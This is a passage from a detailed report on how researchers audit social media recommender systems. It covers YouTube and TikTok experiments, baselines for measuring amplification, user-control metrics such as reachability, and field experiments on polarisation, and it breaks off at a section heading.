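They define a user's preference as the difference between the control and an account that followed a rule:

preference = slant of the user's own videos − slant of the rule-following account's videos

If the control averages 0.15 and the up-next account 0.06, the preference is 0.09. A positive figure means this person watched more right-leaning videos than the recommender alone would have supplied.

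The sample had 125 people, 32 with centrist viewing habits and 93 who watched a lot of far-right news. Far-right viewers made up about 1 percent of the histories in the panel, so a random sample would have contained almost none. With repetitions, the experiment produced 1,304 trajectories of 120 videos each.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the preference from the step in the trail and the kinds of videos in the shared first half. Slant scores in this study have a standard deviation of 0.08, which gives a sense of the size of the coefficients:

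| Rule | Constant | Added for each far-right video in the first half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Up next | 0.029 | 0.003 |
| Random sidebar | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Random homepage | 0.047 | 0.002 |

They read the positive constants as evidence that recommendations have a moderating effect. However, the average gap also includes the history terms, which are added to the constant. For someone with 20 far-right videos in the first half, those terms add about 0.06 under the up-next rule, or twice the constant. Most of the moderation therefore applies to heavy far-right viewers, and the accounts barely differed for centrists. The regression also explains only 3 to 7 percent of the variation, so individual trails differed widely.

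The gap hardly changed with the number of steps, which is evidence against a gradual descent. In the older browsing panel, people who watched several far-right videos in quick succession went on to watch more. A further analysis examined whether the recommender had overreacted to these bursts or the viewers had developed a stronger interest. After bursts of two to four videos, the gap between the control and the rule-following accounts widened. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the viewers' interests had changed, because the recommender had not pushed as hard in the same direction.

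They also measured how quickly YouTube's recommendations change after a user stops watching far-right videos. Each account copied one of 44 far-right viewers for 30 videos and then switched to a centrist's history. Within about 30 more videos, the sidebar recommendations looked like a centrist's. The homepage became neutral on average in about the same time, but it still included a few far-right videos after 90. When the far-right history was 120 videos long, the sidebar recovered just as fast and the homepage more slowly. The accounts watched no far-right videos after the switch, so recommendations would presumably take longer to change for a person who still clicked on one now and then.

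### Earlier recommendations in the replayed history

The control account replayed videos that a real person watched on YouTube in 2021 and 2022, and that person may well have found some of them through recommendations. Hosseinmardi and colleagues acknowledge that viewing is an unobserved mixture of preference and platform design. Their subtraction doesn't separate the two, because it counts any influence the recommender had on that person's viewing as preference.

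Suppose a user watches 30 far-right videos in the second half of her history, 12 of which she picked from her homepage. The up-next account, with the same first half, plays only 10. The definition above attributes the difference of 20 videos to her preference. But if, without recommendations, she would have watched something harmless in place of the 12 homepage videos, then the recommender increased the number of far-right videos she watched from 18 to 30, even though letting it make every choice would have reduced that number to 10.

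Both results would be correct because they measure different things. The experiment measures what happens when a person lets YouTube make every choice. When people ask whether the algorithm is responsible, they mean something closer to what would happen if YouTube stopped recommending videos, which the experiment does not measure.

The fixed rules also leave out the user's own choices. Chen and colleagues recorded both the recommendations that people saw and the ones they followed. On extremist videos, 54 percent of the recommendations shown led to other alternative or extremist channels, compared with 74 percent of the recommendations people followed. These viewers tended to pick the more extreme options. If a sidebar of 30 videos contains a single far-right one, such a viewer may choose it every time, while the random-sidebar account will choose it once in 30 tries on average. The recommender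 may therefore contribute most by showing such videos to the people who are likely to choose them, and no fixed rule will detect this.

The experiment is still good evidence against the popular claim that YouTube pushes passive viewers towards extremism, at least for early 2023. Hosseinmardi and colleagues restrict their claims to the period after 2019 because nobody can recreate the older recommender. Their records cover only desktop computers, they gave each channel a single score, and they compressed months of viewing into two or three days. They found similar results for far-left viewers, and for accounts that also subscribed to the far-right viewers' favourite channels.

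### How the baseline changes the sign

User 540 watched 15 percent far-right items, which was amplification against one baseline and deamplification against another. The table adds two more baselines, with invented shares. Amplification is the observed share divided by the baseline share, minus 1, as in the audit of X.

| Baseline | Far-right share in the baseline | Amplification | Question it answers |
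| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random draw from the catalogue | 12.5% | +20% | Does she watch more of it than the supply alone would give her? |
| Chronological feed from accounts she follows | 10% | +50% | Does ranking add to what she signed up for? |
| Her own earlier viewing | 20% | −25% | Is her mix of videos changing? |
| No recommender, perfect knowledge of the catalogue | 25% | −40% | Does she watch less of it than her tastes would suggest? |

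None of these answers is wrong, but readers need to know the baseline to interpret a headline like "the algorithm amplifies the far right". Each baseline also has problems.

A true random baseline requires the platform to show people random items, which outsiders can't arrange. One public dataset, KuaiRand, comes close. It records what happened when the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou occasionally replaced one video in a user's list with a random one. *When Category Means Move* (2026) uses it to compare random and normal recommendations for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. The comparison covers only part of the real feed, because the random videos came from a filtered pool of 7,583 and the version of the data it uses leaves out normal recommendations from outside that pool. That version also doesn't record a video's position in the list or which video the random one replaced.

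Auditors like to use a chronological feed as the baseline because several platforms offer one and because it reflects the user's decisions about whom to follow. But people often follow accounts that they discovered in the ranked feed. If someone has spent years following angry accounts that the algorithm recommended, their chronological feed will be angry too, and the comparison will understate the algorithm's effect.

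Simulated chronological feeds can make this worse. The data in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) doesn't show who follows whom, so the researchers assume that users follow every account whose posts they engaged with in the previous period. They then divide each user's attention among those accounts in proportion to how much each one posts, so an account that posts 30 times gets three times as much attention as one that posts 10 times. The old algorithm's ranking no longer affects how attention is divided among the accounts, but it helped determine which accounts are included.

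In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025) use the user's own history as the baseline for studying content warnings on films and fan fiction. They divide the share of a user's top recommendations that carry a given warning by the share of the user's past items that carry it, and subtract 1. By this measure, even a random recommender can amplify a warning. If 1 percent of the films someone has watched feature the death of an animal, compared with 5 percent of the catalogue, random recommendations amplify animal deaths by 400 percent on average. For someone who has never watched such a film, the formula would divide by zero, so Kovacs and colleagues add one imaginary film with the warning to the person's history. The results for these users, who may care most about the warning, therefore depend partly on that addition.

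An auditor with new test accounts can use the period before personalisation begins as a baseline. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) compares the share of videos matching an account's interests with two baselines: the account's own rate before amplification began, and a single rate for all accounts with the same interest. Reporting both comparisons shows how much the result depends on the baseline.

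During the 2024 US elections, test accounts on TikTok received more Republican-aligned than Democratic-aligned videos. Republican videos may simply have been more popular, so *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* compares the real feeds with models' predictions of what TikTok would recommend if it used only views, likes, comments, shares and the size of a channel's following. This comparison controls for popularity, but it may also remove some of the algorithm's own effect, since a video collects views partly because TikTok has recommended it.

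A randomised experiment would avoid many, but not all, of these problems. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 studies in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* and noted that people in a control group still feel indirect effects of the recommender through other users. If half of a platform's users switch to a chronological feed, they still see posts by people who have learned which posts the ranked feed promotes. So an experiment on some users can't show what the platform would be like if it had never ranked anything.

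The right baseline depends on the decision. A regulator considering whether to require platforms to offer a chronological feed should compare the ranked feed with a chronological one, even though years of ranking have influenced both. The parents of the fifteen-year-old want to know what she would be watching if the app had not reacted to that first weight-loss clip. For them, comparing her feed with the whole catalogue is nearly useless, and her own feed from before that evening would be a better starting point.

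### Engagement and stated preferences

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues treat choices as a guide to what users value, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues call what is left after their subtraction a preference. Economists call wants inferred from behaviour in this way "revealed preferences". But people also click on things they later wish they had not seen, so such a measure can count a click made out of habit or momentary anger as a sign of what they want.

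*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compares Twitter's ranked feed with a chronological one by asking users to rate posts from both. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that the ranked feed would have shown each person, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants rated all the posts in random order, without knowing which feed each came from. One question was whether they wanted to see posts like this one on Twitter.

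Posts in the ranked feed were more partisan and more hostile towards the other political side than posts in the chronological feed, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Readers also perceived their authors as angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations. After reading the ranked posts, people felt worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

Participants liked the posts in the ranked feed only slightly better overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Researchers who measured only time or clicks would have concluded that users preferred it.

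Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten posts that person had rated highest out of about 20. It was less angry and less partisan than the ranked feed. But nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing posts by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed at about the same level. Giving people what they say they want may therefore make their feeds calmer but more one-sided. The researchers caution that they had only about 20 posts per person, about half of which Twitter had picked for engagement.

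They also concede that the chronological baseline is weak, since the ranked feed influences whom people follow. Their participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the study covered only a single moment for each participant.

Stated preferences can also miss some of what users choose. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), an audit of news recommenders, found that readers' most-clicked category was among their stated interests 77 percent of the time, but the stated interests did not capture the wider variety of what they clicked on. Only 11 percent of the clicks that the researchers could check went to an article on that day's recorded recommendation list. For the other clicks, the list provides little evidence of how the reader found the article.

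More recent evidence from X suggests why what users engage with can differ from what they say they want. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 American users in September and October 2024 about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal security. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed, and estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in the ranked feed.

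They then compared each person's ranking of the values with the rankings in the data. A correlation of 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. Posts from followed accounts matched people's values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that the algorithm amplified had a slight negative correlation with people's values, at −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

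Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. Both Democrats and Republicans tended to like and repost content that fitted their values. The posts that Democrats replied to went slightly against their values, probably because people reply to argue. Replies made up less than 7 percent of all engagement, but according to code Twitter published in 2023, the ranking could give a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If 7 of every 100 interactions are replies and the rest are likes, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total weight. Someone who argues with a post receives more posts like it and argues with those too.

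This explanation remains a hypothesis. The engagement data covers only 961 actions by 149 people, Epstein and colleagues did not test the mechanism experimentally, and X has replaced its ranking system since they collected the data. But it points to a risk for any audit that infers preferences from behaviour. If the auditor's behaviour policy treats every reply as a sign of interest, it will model users as wanting more of the posts that annoyed them.

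## Measuring how much control users have over what they are shown

A user's feed may contain only dog videos because the recommender ignores the user's other interests, or because the user has no other interests. *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Akpinar, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar example to argue that an auditor can't distinguish these cases from the recommendations alone. The auditor has to change what the user does and see whether the feed changes too. If the user starts watching videos about volcanoes and the feed stays full of dog videos, the user has little control over it.

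### An intervention, an outcome and a metric

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a general method. The method starts from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. For the fifteen-year-old on the short-video app, the recommendations depend on her own history and everyone else's. Her feedback depends on what she has just seen, her initial preferences, her history and possibly other users' feedback. Her feedback then becomes part of her history.

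To define a causal measure on this graph, an auditor makes three choices:

1. The intervention is the variable that the auditor sets. For example, the teenager skips every weight-loss clip for a week.
2. The outcome is the variable that might respond, such as her next 200 recommendations.
3. The metric turns the outcome into one number, such as the share of those recommendations that concern weight loss.

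Sharma and colleagues sort existing measures by the kind of question they answer:

| Type | Question | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Associational | What does the system recommend as things stand? | The diversity of a feed, or the average popularity of the recommended items |
| Interventional | What happens if someone changes one thing? | How a user's ratings respond to different recommendations, or to other people's ratings |
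| Counterfactual | What would have happened if the past had been different? | The feed the teenager would have today if she had skipped the first weight-loss clip |

To measure how much control users have, an auditor changes a user's behaviour and observes how the recommendations change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues did this when they switched accounts from a far-right viewer's history to a centrist's and timed how long YouTube's recommendations took to respond. Most existing causal measures instead change the recommendations and observe how users react.

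### Reachability

Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, asked which items a user could get recommended by changing their own ratings. Curmei, Dean and Recht (2021), in *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability*, extended this to systems that choose partly at random. For one step, Sharma and colleagues write the reachability of item j as

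reachability = max over f of E[P(Aₜ₊₁ = j | do(Oₜ = f(Aₜ)))]

Aₜ is what the system recommends now, and Oₜ is the user's feedback. The rule f assigns feedback to each possible recommendation, and "do" means that the auditor sets the feedback instead of waiting for it. The expectation is an average over the possible recommendations, and the maximum is the value under the best rule.

Suppose the app is equally likely to show the teenager a weight-loss clip or a recipe, and she wants to see a certain comedy sketch next. The table gives the probability that the sketch follows.

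| Clip shown now | If she watches it | If she skips it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight loss | 2% | 10% |
| Recipe | 6% | 4% |

Her best rule is to skip the weight-loss clip and watch the recipe, so the sketch's reachability is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8 percent. If she normally watches both, the probability is 4 percent, and the lift, which is the ratio of reachability to this probability, is 2. Her parents would want to know how low she can push the probability of another weight-loss clip, which the same formula gives with a minimum in place of the maximum.

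Curmei and colleagues prefer the maximum to an average because it needs no model of human behaviour. The auditor only has to know which responses the interface allows. But the maximum describes someone who knows exactly how the system will react, so it is an upper limit on a real person's control.

Sharma and colleagues extend the formula to several steps in two ways. Future reachability lets the user choose responses over the next k rounds, while the system keeps adapting and recommending different items. Past reachability measures what the system would recommend today if the user had rated the same items differently over the last k rounds. Low future reachability means that the user can't steer the feed from now on, while a narrow feed with high past reachability is partly the result of the user's own earlier choices.

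### Stability

Users also have less control if strangers can change their feeds. Sharma and colleagues measure this by letting one user alter their feedback and comparing another user's recommendations before and after:

instability = max over f of E[d(P(A₁ after user 2 follows f), P(A₁ before))]

A₁ is what the system recommends to user 1, and d is the Hellinger distance between two sets of probabilities, which is 0 for identical sets and 1 for sets with no possible outcomes in common. If a stranger's ratings change the teenager's next clip from an even chance of dance or comedy to an 80 percent chance of dance and a 20 percent chance of comedy, the distance is √(1 − √(0.5 × 0.8) − √(0.5 × 0.2)), or about 0.23.

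Akpinar and colleagues point out that an unstable recommender is easy to manipulate, because a small group can change what everyone else sees by engaging heavily with certain items.

### What it costs to estimate them from outside

An auditor who has the model can calculate how each rating affects the result. A black-box auditor can estimate this by trial. The auditor takes the list of ratings θ, shifts all of them slightly in a random direction z, then shifts them the opposite way, and compares the target item's probability:

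slope ≈ [P(θ + εz) − P(θ − εz)] / 2ε

The auditor repeatedly moves the ratings in whichever direction raises the probability. In Sharma and colleagues' tests, this method found the same instability as the method with full access. For reachability it found a smaller gain, so a black-box audit may understate users' control.

The number of steps depends on how many responses the auditor must choose. Past reachability over five rounds involves five ratings. Future reachability needs a planned response to every item in each of the five rounds, or 18,530 responses for a catalogue of 3,706 films.

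An audit of a live platform needs much more data, because the auditor sees recommendations but not their probabilities. Distinguishing a 1.5 percent share from a 1 percent share takes about 7,700 recommendations for each version, by the sample-size formula for the hiring filter. One step of the search would therefore take over 15,000 recommendations, and the auditor would need fresh accounts throughout. Stability is even harder to measure, because one account among a billion probably has too little influence to detect.

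### Experiments on film ratings

Sharma and colleagues tested their measures on MovieLens, a public dataset of about a million ratings by 6,040 people, using two recommenders, matrix factorisation and a recurrent network. Matrix factorisation describes each user and each film by a list of 100 numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the lists together. The recurrent network processes each user's ratings in order, so their sequence can affect its predictions.

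On average, users had more reachability with matrix factorisation and more stability with the recurrent network. With matrix factorisation, most pairs of users had an instability close to 0 or close to 1, so a stranger could usually change a user's recommendations either hardly at all or almost completely. Very active users caused more instability than moderately active ones (0.30 against 0.19 on average). Users could reach more over five rounds than over one, but so could strangers who wanted to interfere.

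They also varied how random the recommendations were. The probability of recommending each film is proportional to exp(β × predicted rating), so a higher β means less randomness. If two films have predicted ratings of 4 and 3.5, the first is 1.5 times as likely to be recommended as the second at β = 0.8 and 12 times as likely at β = 5. The paper's introduction and conclusion describe the effect of randomness inconsistently, but its results clearly show larger lifts with less randomness. Most lifts were barely above 1 at β = 0.8, while several were around 1,000 at β = 5. Stability also improved as randomness fell.

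Reducing randomness therefore seems to help on both counts, at least within the range tested. But the trend in stability can't continue down to β = 0, where the system would ignore everyone's ratings and strangers couldn't affect what a user is shown.

Retraining after every rating would take too long, so the researchers obtained the matrix factorisation results by updating only the numbers representing the user when measuring reachability, and only those representing the films when measuring stability. A commercial system updates both and learns from watching time as well as ratings.

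### Feed controls on TikTok

Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested the controls in TikTok's phone app with a method that comes close to running the same user twice. They trained a test account and recorded the data sent about what it had watched and skipped. They then sent the same data from new accounts to create clones of the original. To check the method, they requested the next 200 videos for one original and four clones. All five had statistically indistinguishable shares of cooking videos, far higher than those of three untrained accounts.

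The main experiment had 15 runs, five each on cooking, fitness and sports betting, and each run had three phases of 200 videos:

1. An account searched for the topic and watched 25 of the results. It then browsed its For You feed, watching videos on the topic and skipping the rest.
2. Four clones tried to get rid of the topic. Two skipped every video. The other two watched each video on the topic and then marked it "Not Interested".
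3. One account from each pair carried on as before, while its twin went back to watching the topic.

Training worked quickly. Sports betting made up 44.5 percent of the first 200 videos, compared with 1.5 percent for an untrained account.

A separate experiment on cooking, with two clones per condition, gives the clearest effect sizes:

| What the clones did | Cooking videos in the feed | Reduction |
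| --- | --- | --- |
| Kept watching them | 30.5% | |
| Skipped them | 16% | 47.5% |
| Marked them "Not Interested" | 4.75% | 84.4% |

The last figure did not differ significantly from an untrained account's. "Not Interested" reduced how much of the topic was shown significantly more than skipping did in ten of the 15 main runs, and the two had about the same effect in the other five.

The effect often disappeared when an account changed its behaviour. Among accounts that had skipped the topic and then returned to it, 11 of 15 received significantly more of it than the twin that kept skipping. Among those that had used the button, 5 of 15 did. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse. It is a serious weakness for someone trying to give up gambling, since a few bad evenings could undo weeks of effort, but it is appropriate for someone who has rediscovered cooking. The app can't easily distinguish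 these users by what they watch, and a button that meant "never show me this, whatever I do" would serve the gambler better.

The test accounts were also more persistent than most people would be, and they never took up a new interest that might have displaced the old one. Kaplan and colleagues therefore don't claim that real users would get the same results.

### Two earlier tests of YouTube's controls

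Two studies from 2022 reached very different conclusions about the same buttons on YouTube. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) describes an experiment run for Mozilla with 22,722 volunteers. A browser extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video and randomly assigned each volunteer to a group. Depending on the group, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, or none. The researchers then counted "bad recommendations", which were later recommendations that closely resembled a video the volunteer had rejected.

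In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), Liu, Wu and Resnick used test accounts in August 2022. Each account watched 40 videos on one of four political or anti-religious topics, then repeated a single action 40 times to try to remove the topic from its recommendations. The table compares the results.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (volunteers) | Fall in the topic's share of the homepage (test accounts) |
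| --- | --- | --- |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |

The studies disagree most about "Not interested", partly because they counted different things. The volunteers' figures, from Mozilla's *Does this button work?*, include the sidebar beside a playing video, where Liu and colleagues found no significant effect from any control. The figures also cover only pairs of videos at high risk of being similar.

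The users also differed. A test account had 40 videos in its history and only rejected one topic repeatedly, whereas a volunteer might have years of history, reject one horror clip and go on to watch another. Liu and colleagues' figures are therefore closer to the most control a user could achieve, and the volunteers' figures are closer to what people get in practice. The test-account percentages also come from small samples of five accounts and 50 homepage recommendations for each topic and action.

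YouTube rejected the volunteer study. A company spokesperson, quoted by Bonggolto in *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, said it failed to "take into account how our systems actually work". That criticism is true of any black-box audit, and it doesn't explain why YouTube kept showing volunteers videos they didn't want.

### Users who choose their clicks strategically

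People who don't trust the buttons may try to steer the feed with their ordinary behaviour. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, distinguish two kinds of user. A naive user picks whichever response B gives the most enjoyment from the current item Z:

maximise U(Z, B)

A strategic user picks a behaviour policy that maximises expected enjoyment over all T rounds, given how they think the algorithm works:

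maximise E[U(Z₁, B₁) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)]

Suppose a cat video is worth 3 points to a user who watches it and nothing to one who skips it. The user believes that after watching it, the next ten videos will be cat videos worth 0.5 points each, and that after skipping it, the next ten will be a varied mix of videos worth 1 point each. Watching gives 3 + 5 = 8 points and skipping gives 10. A naive user watches the video and a strategic user skips it, although both like it equally.

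To test whether people behave this way, Cen and colleagues built a music player and recruited 750 people, then analysed data from 657 of them. The player chose songs at random, regardless of what participants did, so any difference in behaviour had to come from what they believed. Before a five-minute session, the researchers told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing. Separately, half of the participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half thought the study was about the general public's taste.

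Participants who believed that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those who believed that listening time mattered. Those who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more likes and dislikes than those who didn't, and skipped three more songs within the first five seconds.

The listening-time group used likes less than the group with no information, even though its instructions never mentioned likes. Hints in the instructions therefore don't explain this difference. The effect of expecting recommendations is less certain, because people who are promised personal recommendations may simply pay more attention.

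In a survey afterwards, about 47 percent of participants described behaving strategically on the platforms they normally use. One hated a Blink-182 song but clicked "like" on it in the player to get more punk. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts. The 47 percent figure is rough because ChatGPT classified the answers and its totals varied a lot between attempts. Participants were also told how the experiment's algorithm worked, which real platforms rarely explain, and the experiment did not test whether these strategies improve anyone's recommendations.

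If even a minority of users choose their clicks to shape their feeds, clicks are a poor record of what people want. A company that tests a new algorithm and sees more likes may conclude that users prefer it, when they are liking more posts to correct what it shows them. An auditor can also misread clicks when comparing feeds. In a chronological feed, a click has no effect on later posts, so someone who avoided cat videos in a ranked feed to keep from being shown more might start watching them. An auditor who used clicks from the ranked feed to predict behaviour in the chronological one would miss this change, even though the person's tastes had stayed the same.

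Errors in the other direction are also possible. *You Don't Bring Me Flowers* (2025) found that users in Kuaishou's KuaiRand data sometimes flagged videos as unwanted after watching them for a long time.

### Controls that go unused

Liu and colleagues surveyed 300 American adults, adjusted the results to match YouTube's adult users, and estimated that 44 percent of those users didn't know about the "Not interested" button, so it couldn't help them. Of those who knew about it and had received unwanted recommendations, 83 percent had used it. TikTok's version is also hard to find, because users have to open the share menu or press and hold on a video.

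These figures suggest that about 46 percent of people with unwanted recommendations use the YouTube button. If it removed 88 percent of unwanted videos for each of them, the average reduction across the whole group would be 41 percent. If it removed 11 percent, as it did for the volunteers, the average would be 5 percent. The 41 percent figure is generous because it assumes that anyone who has ever pressed the button presses it as persistently as a test account. It is also an average, and more than half of the group would see no reduction because they do not use the button.

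People seem to give more feedback when the button is easier to reach. In Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, volunteers with the one-click button gave feedback about 80 times per 1,000 videos, compared with 37 times for those who had only YouTube's own controls. The difference was not statistically significant because a few people gave far more feedback than the rest. It became significant, at 50 times compared with 23, when the researchers left out everyone who had given feedback more than 50 times. But selecting participants by the behaviour under study weakens the comparison, so the doubling is plausible but not established.

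Some newer designs prompt users for their preferences during scrolling, so users don't have to find a button. *Compass* (2026), for example, describes a feed that can suggest a new filter after someone dislikes a video. Users can still swipe past the prompt.

A better interface doesn't help people who don't want to use it. A fifteen-year-old may know which button changes her feed but never press it, because in the moment she wants to see the next weight-loss clip. An audit would find that the button works, but users like her would still see whatever the feed shows by default.

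## Experiments on whether recommendations change people

Extra weight-loss clips in the fifteen-year-old's feed matter mainly if they change how she thinks, feels or eats. Test accounts cannot show whether they do. A scripted account has no thoughts or feelings to change, and if an auditor programs it to become unhappier with every clip, the unhappiness is the auditor's assumption. A language model playing a teenager has the same limitation, because its answers after a hundred clips are evidence about the model rather than about teenagers. Measuring how a feed affects what its users think therefore requires experiments on real people.

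There are four main ways to arrange this:

- The platform changes the ranking for a random group of its users. Facebook, as Stray and colleagues recount, has increased voter turnout with a message pinned to the top of the feed, and has altered the emotions in people's posts by changing what they saw. Such experiments can be very large, but outsiders need the company's cooperation.
- A browser extension reorders the feed on a volunteer's computer before it appears on the screen. This doesn't need the company's permission, but the extension can't reach the phone app.
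- Researchers build a replica of the platform and control everything on it. Participants know that they are in a study, and they usually stay for less than an hour.
- Researchers pay users to keep a setting that the platform already offers, such as a chronological feed. This tests the real algorithm, but the researchers mostly have to trust people to stick to the setting.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

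Meta let academics run experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In one, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one for three months. The researchers had expected this to reduce polarisation, according to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*.

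The switch changed people's feeds considerably. UT Austin's *First findings shed light on role of social media algorithms* (2023) reports that Facebook users saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. They also saw more political and untrustworthy content, and less uncivil content. But the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. Princeton SPIA (2023) describes a companion experiment that removed reshared posts from some users' Facebook feeds, also for three months. It had no detectable effect on opinions either.

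A dispute followed over the ranked feed used as the comparison. After the election, Facebook had introduced temporary emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these measures reduced misinformation in the ranked feed. The chronological feed therefore looked worse on misinformation than it would have against Facebook's ordinary algorithm. Michael Wagner, the project's independent rapporteur, told the journal Science that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been forthcoming, according to Courthouse News.

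The criticism is mostly about what people saw. The finding on attitudes still holds for the two feeds as they ran, but the ranked feed used unusually cautious settings for part of the experiment.

### A replica of YouTube

*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* describes four experiments on a site that resembled YouTube, with 8,883 American recruits. In three of them, participants first answered questions about gun control or the minimum wage. About a week later they went to the site, where the session ran as follows:

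1. The participant watched a liberal or conservative video on the topic. People with clear views got one they agreed with, and moderates got either kind at random.
2. The site offered four videos from YouTube's own recommendations. In the slanted version, three of them took the same side as the video just watched. In the balanced version, two did.
3. The participant picked one and watched at least 30 seconds of it. After up to five videos, the participant answered the questions again.

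People watched for 23 minutes on average. The main outcome was an index of policy views, from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

The slanted version raised the share of like-minded videos that people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives, with the latter equal to about half a video over four choices. Policy views moved detectably in only two comparisons, both in the third experiment. Conservatives shifted 0.03 to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video shifted by 0.05.

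The gun control experiment found no detectable effect on conservatives, and the 95 percent confidence interval had an upper limit of 0.04. An average shift to the right of more than 0.04, in that group and on that topic, would therefore be hard to reconcile with the data. A shift of 0.04 would occur if 16 percent of people moved one step to the right on every five-point question and everyone else's answers stayed the same. The result is compatible with no effect or a modest one from a single session, and it can't show what hundreds of sessions would do.

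The experiments could detect persuasion by the videos themselves, although the mix of recommendations around them mostly had no detectable effect. On the slanted version, moderates who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. The fourth experiment showed people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage instead of letting them choose. Sequences that became steadily more extreme had no more effect than sequences that stayed at one level.

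The recommendations came from YouTube but did not depend on the participant's own history, so these experiments test a slanted feed more than a personalised one. The researchers also excluded people who took part twice or did not engage, which left 6,044 of the 7,851 recruits in the first three experiments. Still, their result agrees with a longer experiment they cite, in which Haroon and others nudged the recommendation algorithm towards balanced news for more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. The nudge led people to watch more news but did not detectably change their attitudes.

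### Reordering hostile posts on X

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one kind of post increases affective polarisation, meaning dislike of the other party as distinct from disagreement over policy. The ten-day experiment took place in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer.

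A browser extension sent each participant's For You feed to a server, where a language model scored the political posts on eight attitudes. These included hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

After three days of ordinary use, the extension reordered the treatment groups' feeds for seven days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed, so the treated half saw 91 percent fewer of them than the control group. In a parallel experiment, with 529 people, it added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which increased exposure by 23 percent.

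The table shows the effects reported in the preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), on scales from 0 to 100 with 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Outcome | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth towards the other party, the day after | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth towards the other party, while scrolling | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
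| Anger, while scrolling | −5.05 (−7.68 to −2.42) | +5.13 (2.05 to 8.22) |
| Sadness, while scrolling | −3.68 (−6.42 to −0.94) | +4.38 (1.00 to 7.76) |

A change of two degrees on a hundred-degree scale is small, although Piccardi and colleagues calculate that American feelings towards the other party took about three years to cool by that amount. The confidence intervals for the change in warmth the day after only just exclude zero. The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by then, and nobody measured how long the change in warmth lasted. The reordering had no significant effect on time spent on X, likes or reposts. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no impact on their experience, so they are unlikely to have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for.

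Oddly, adding 23 percent more hostile posts had about as large an effect as removing 91 percent of them. The intervals are so wide that the true effects could be quite different, so we can learn little from the experiment about how the effect grows with exposure.

The experiment is good evidence that hostile posts affect how people feel about their opponents. It doesn't show whether X's algorithm polarises people, because it compares X's feed with two altered versions of it. Answering that question would also require knowing how many hostile posts the algorithm adds. Morosini and colleagues' test accounts received about a third more polarising posts in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, but their definition of a polarising post was different, so the two results can't simply be multiplied.

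### Switching X's algorithm on and off

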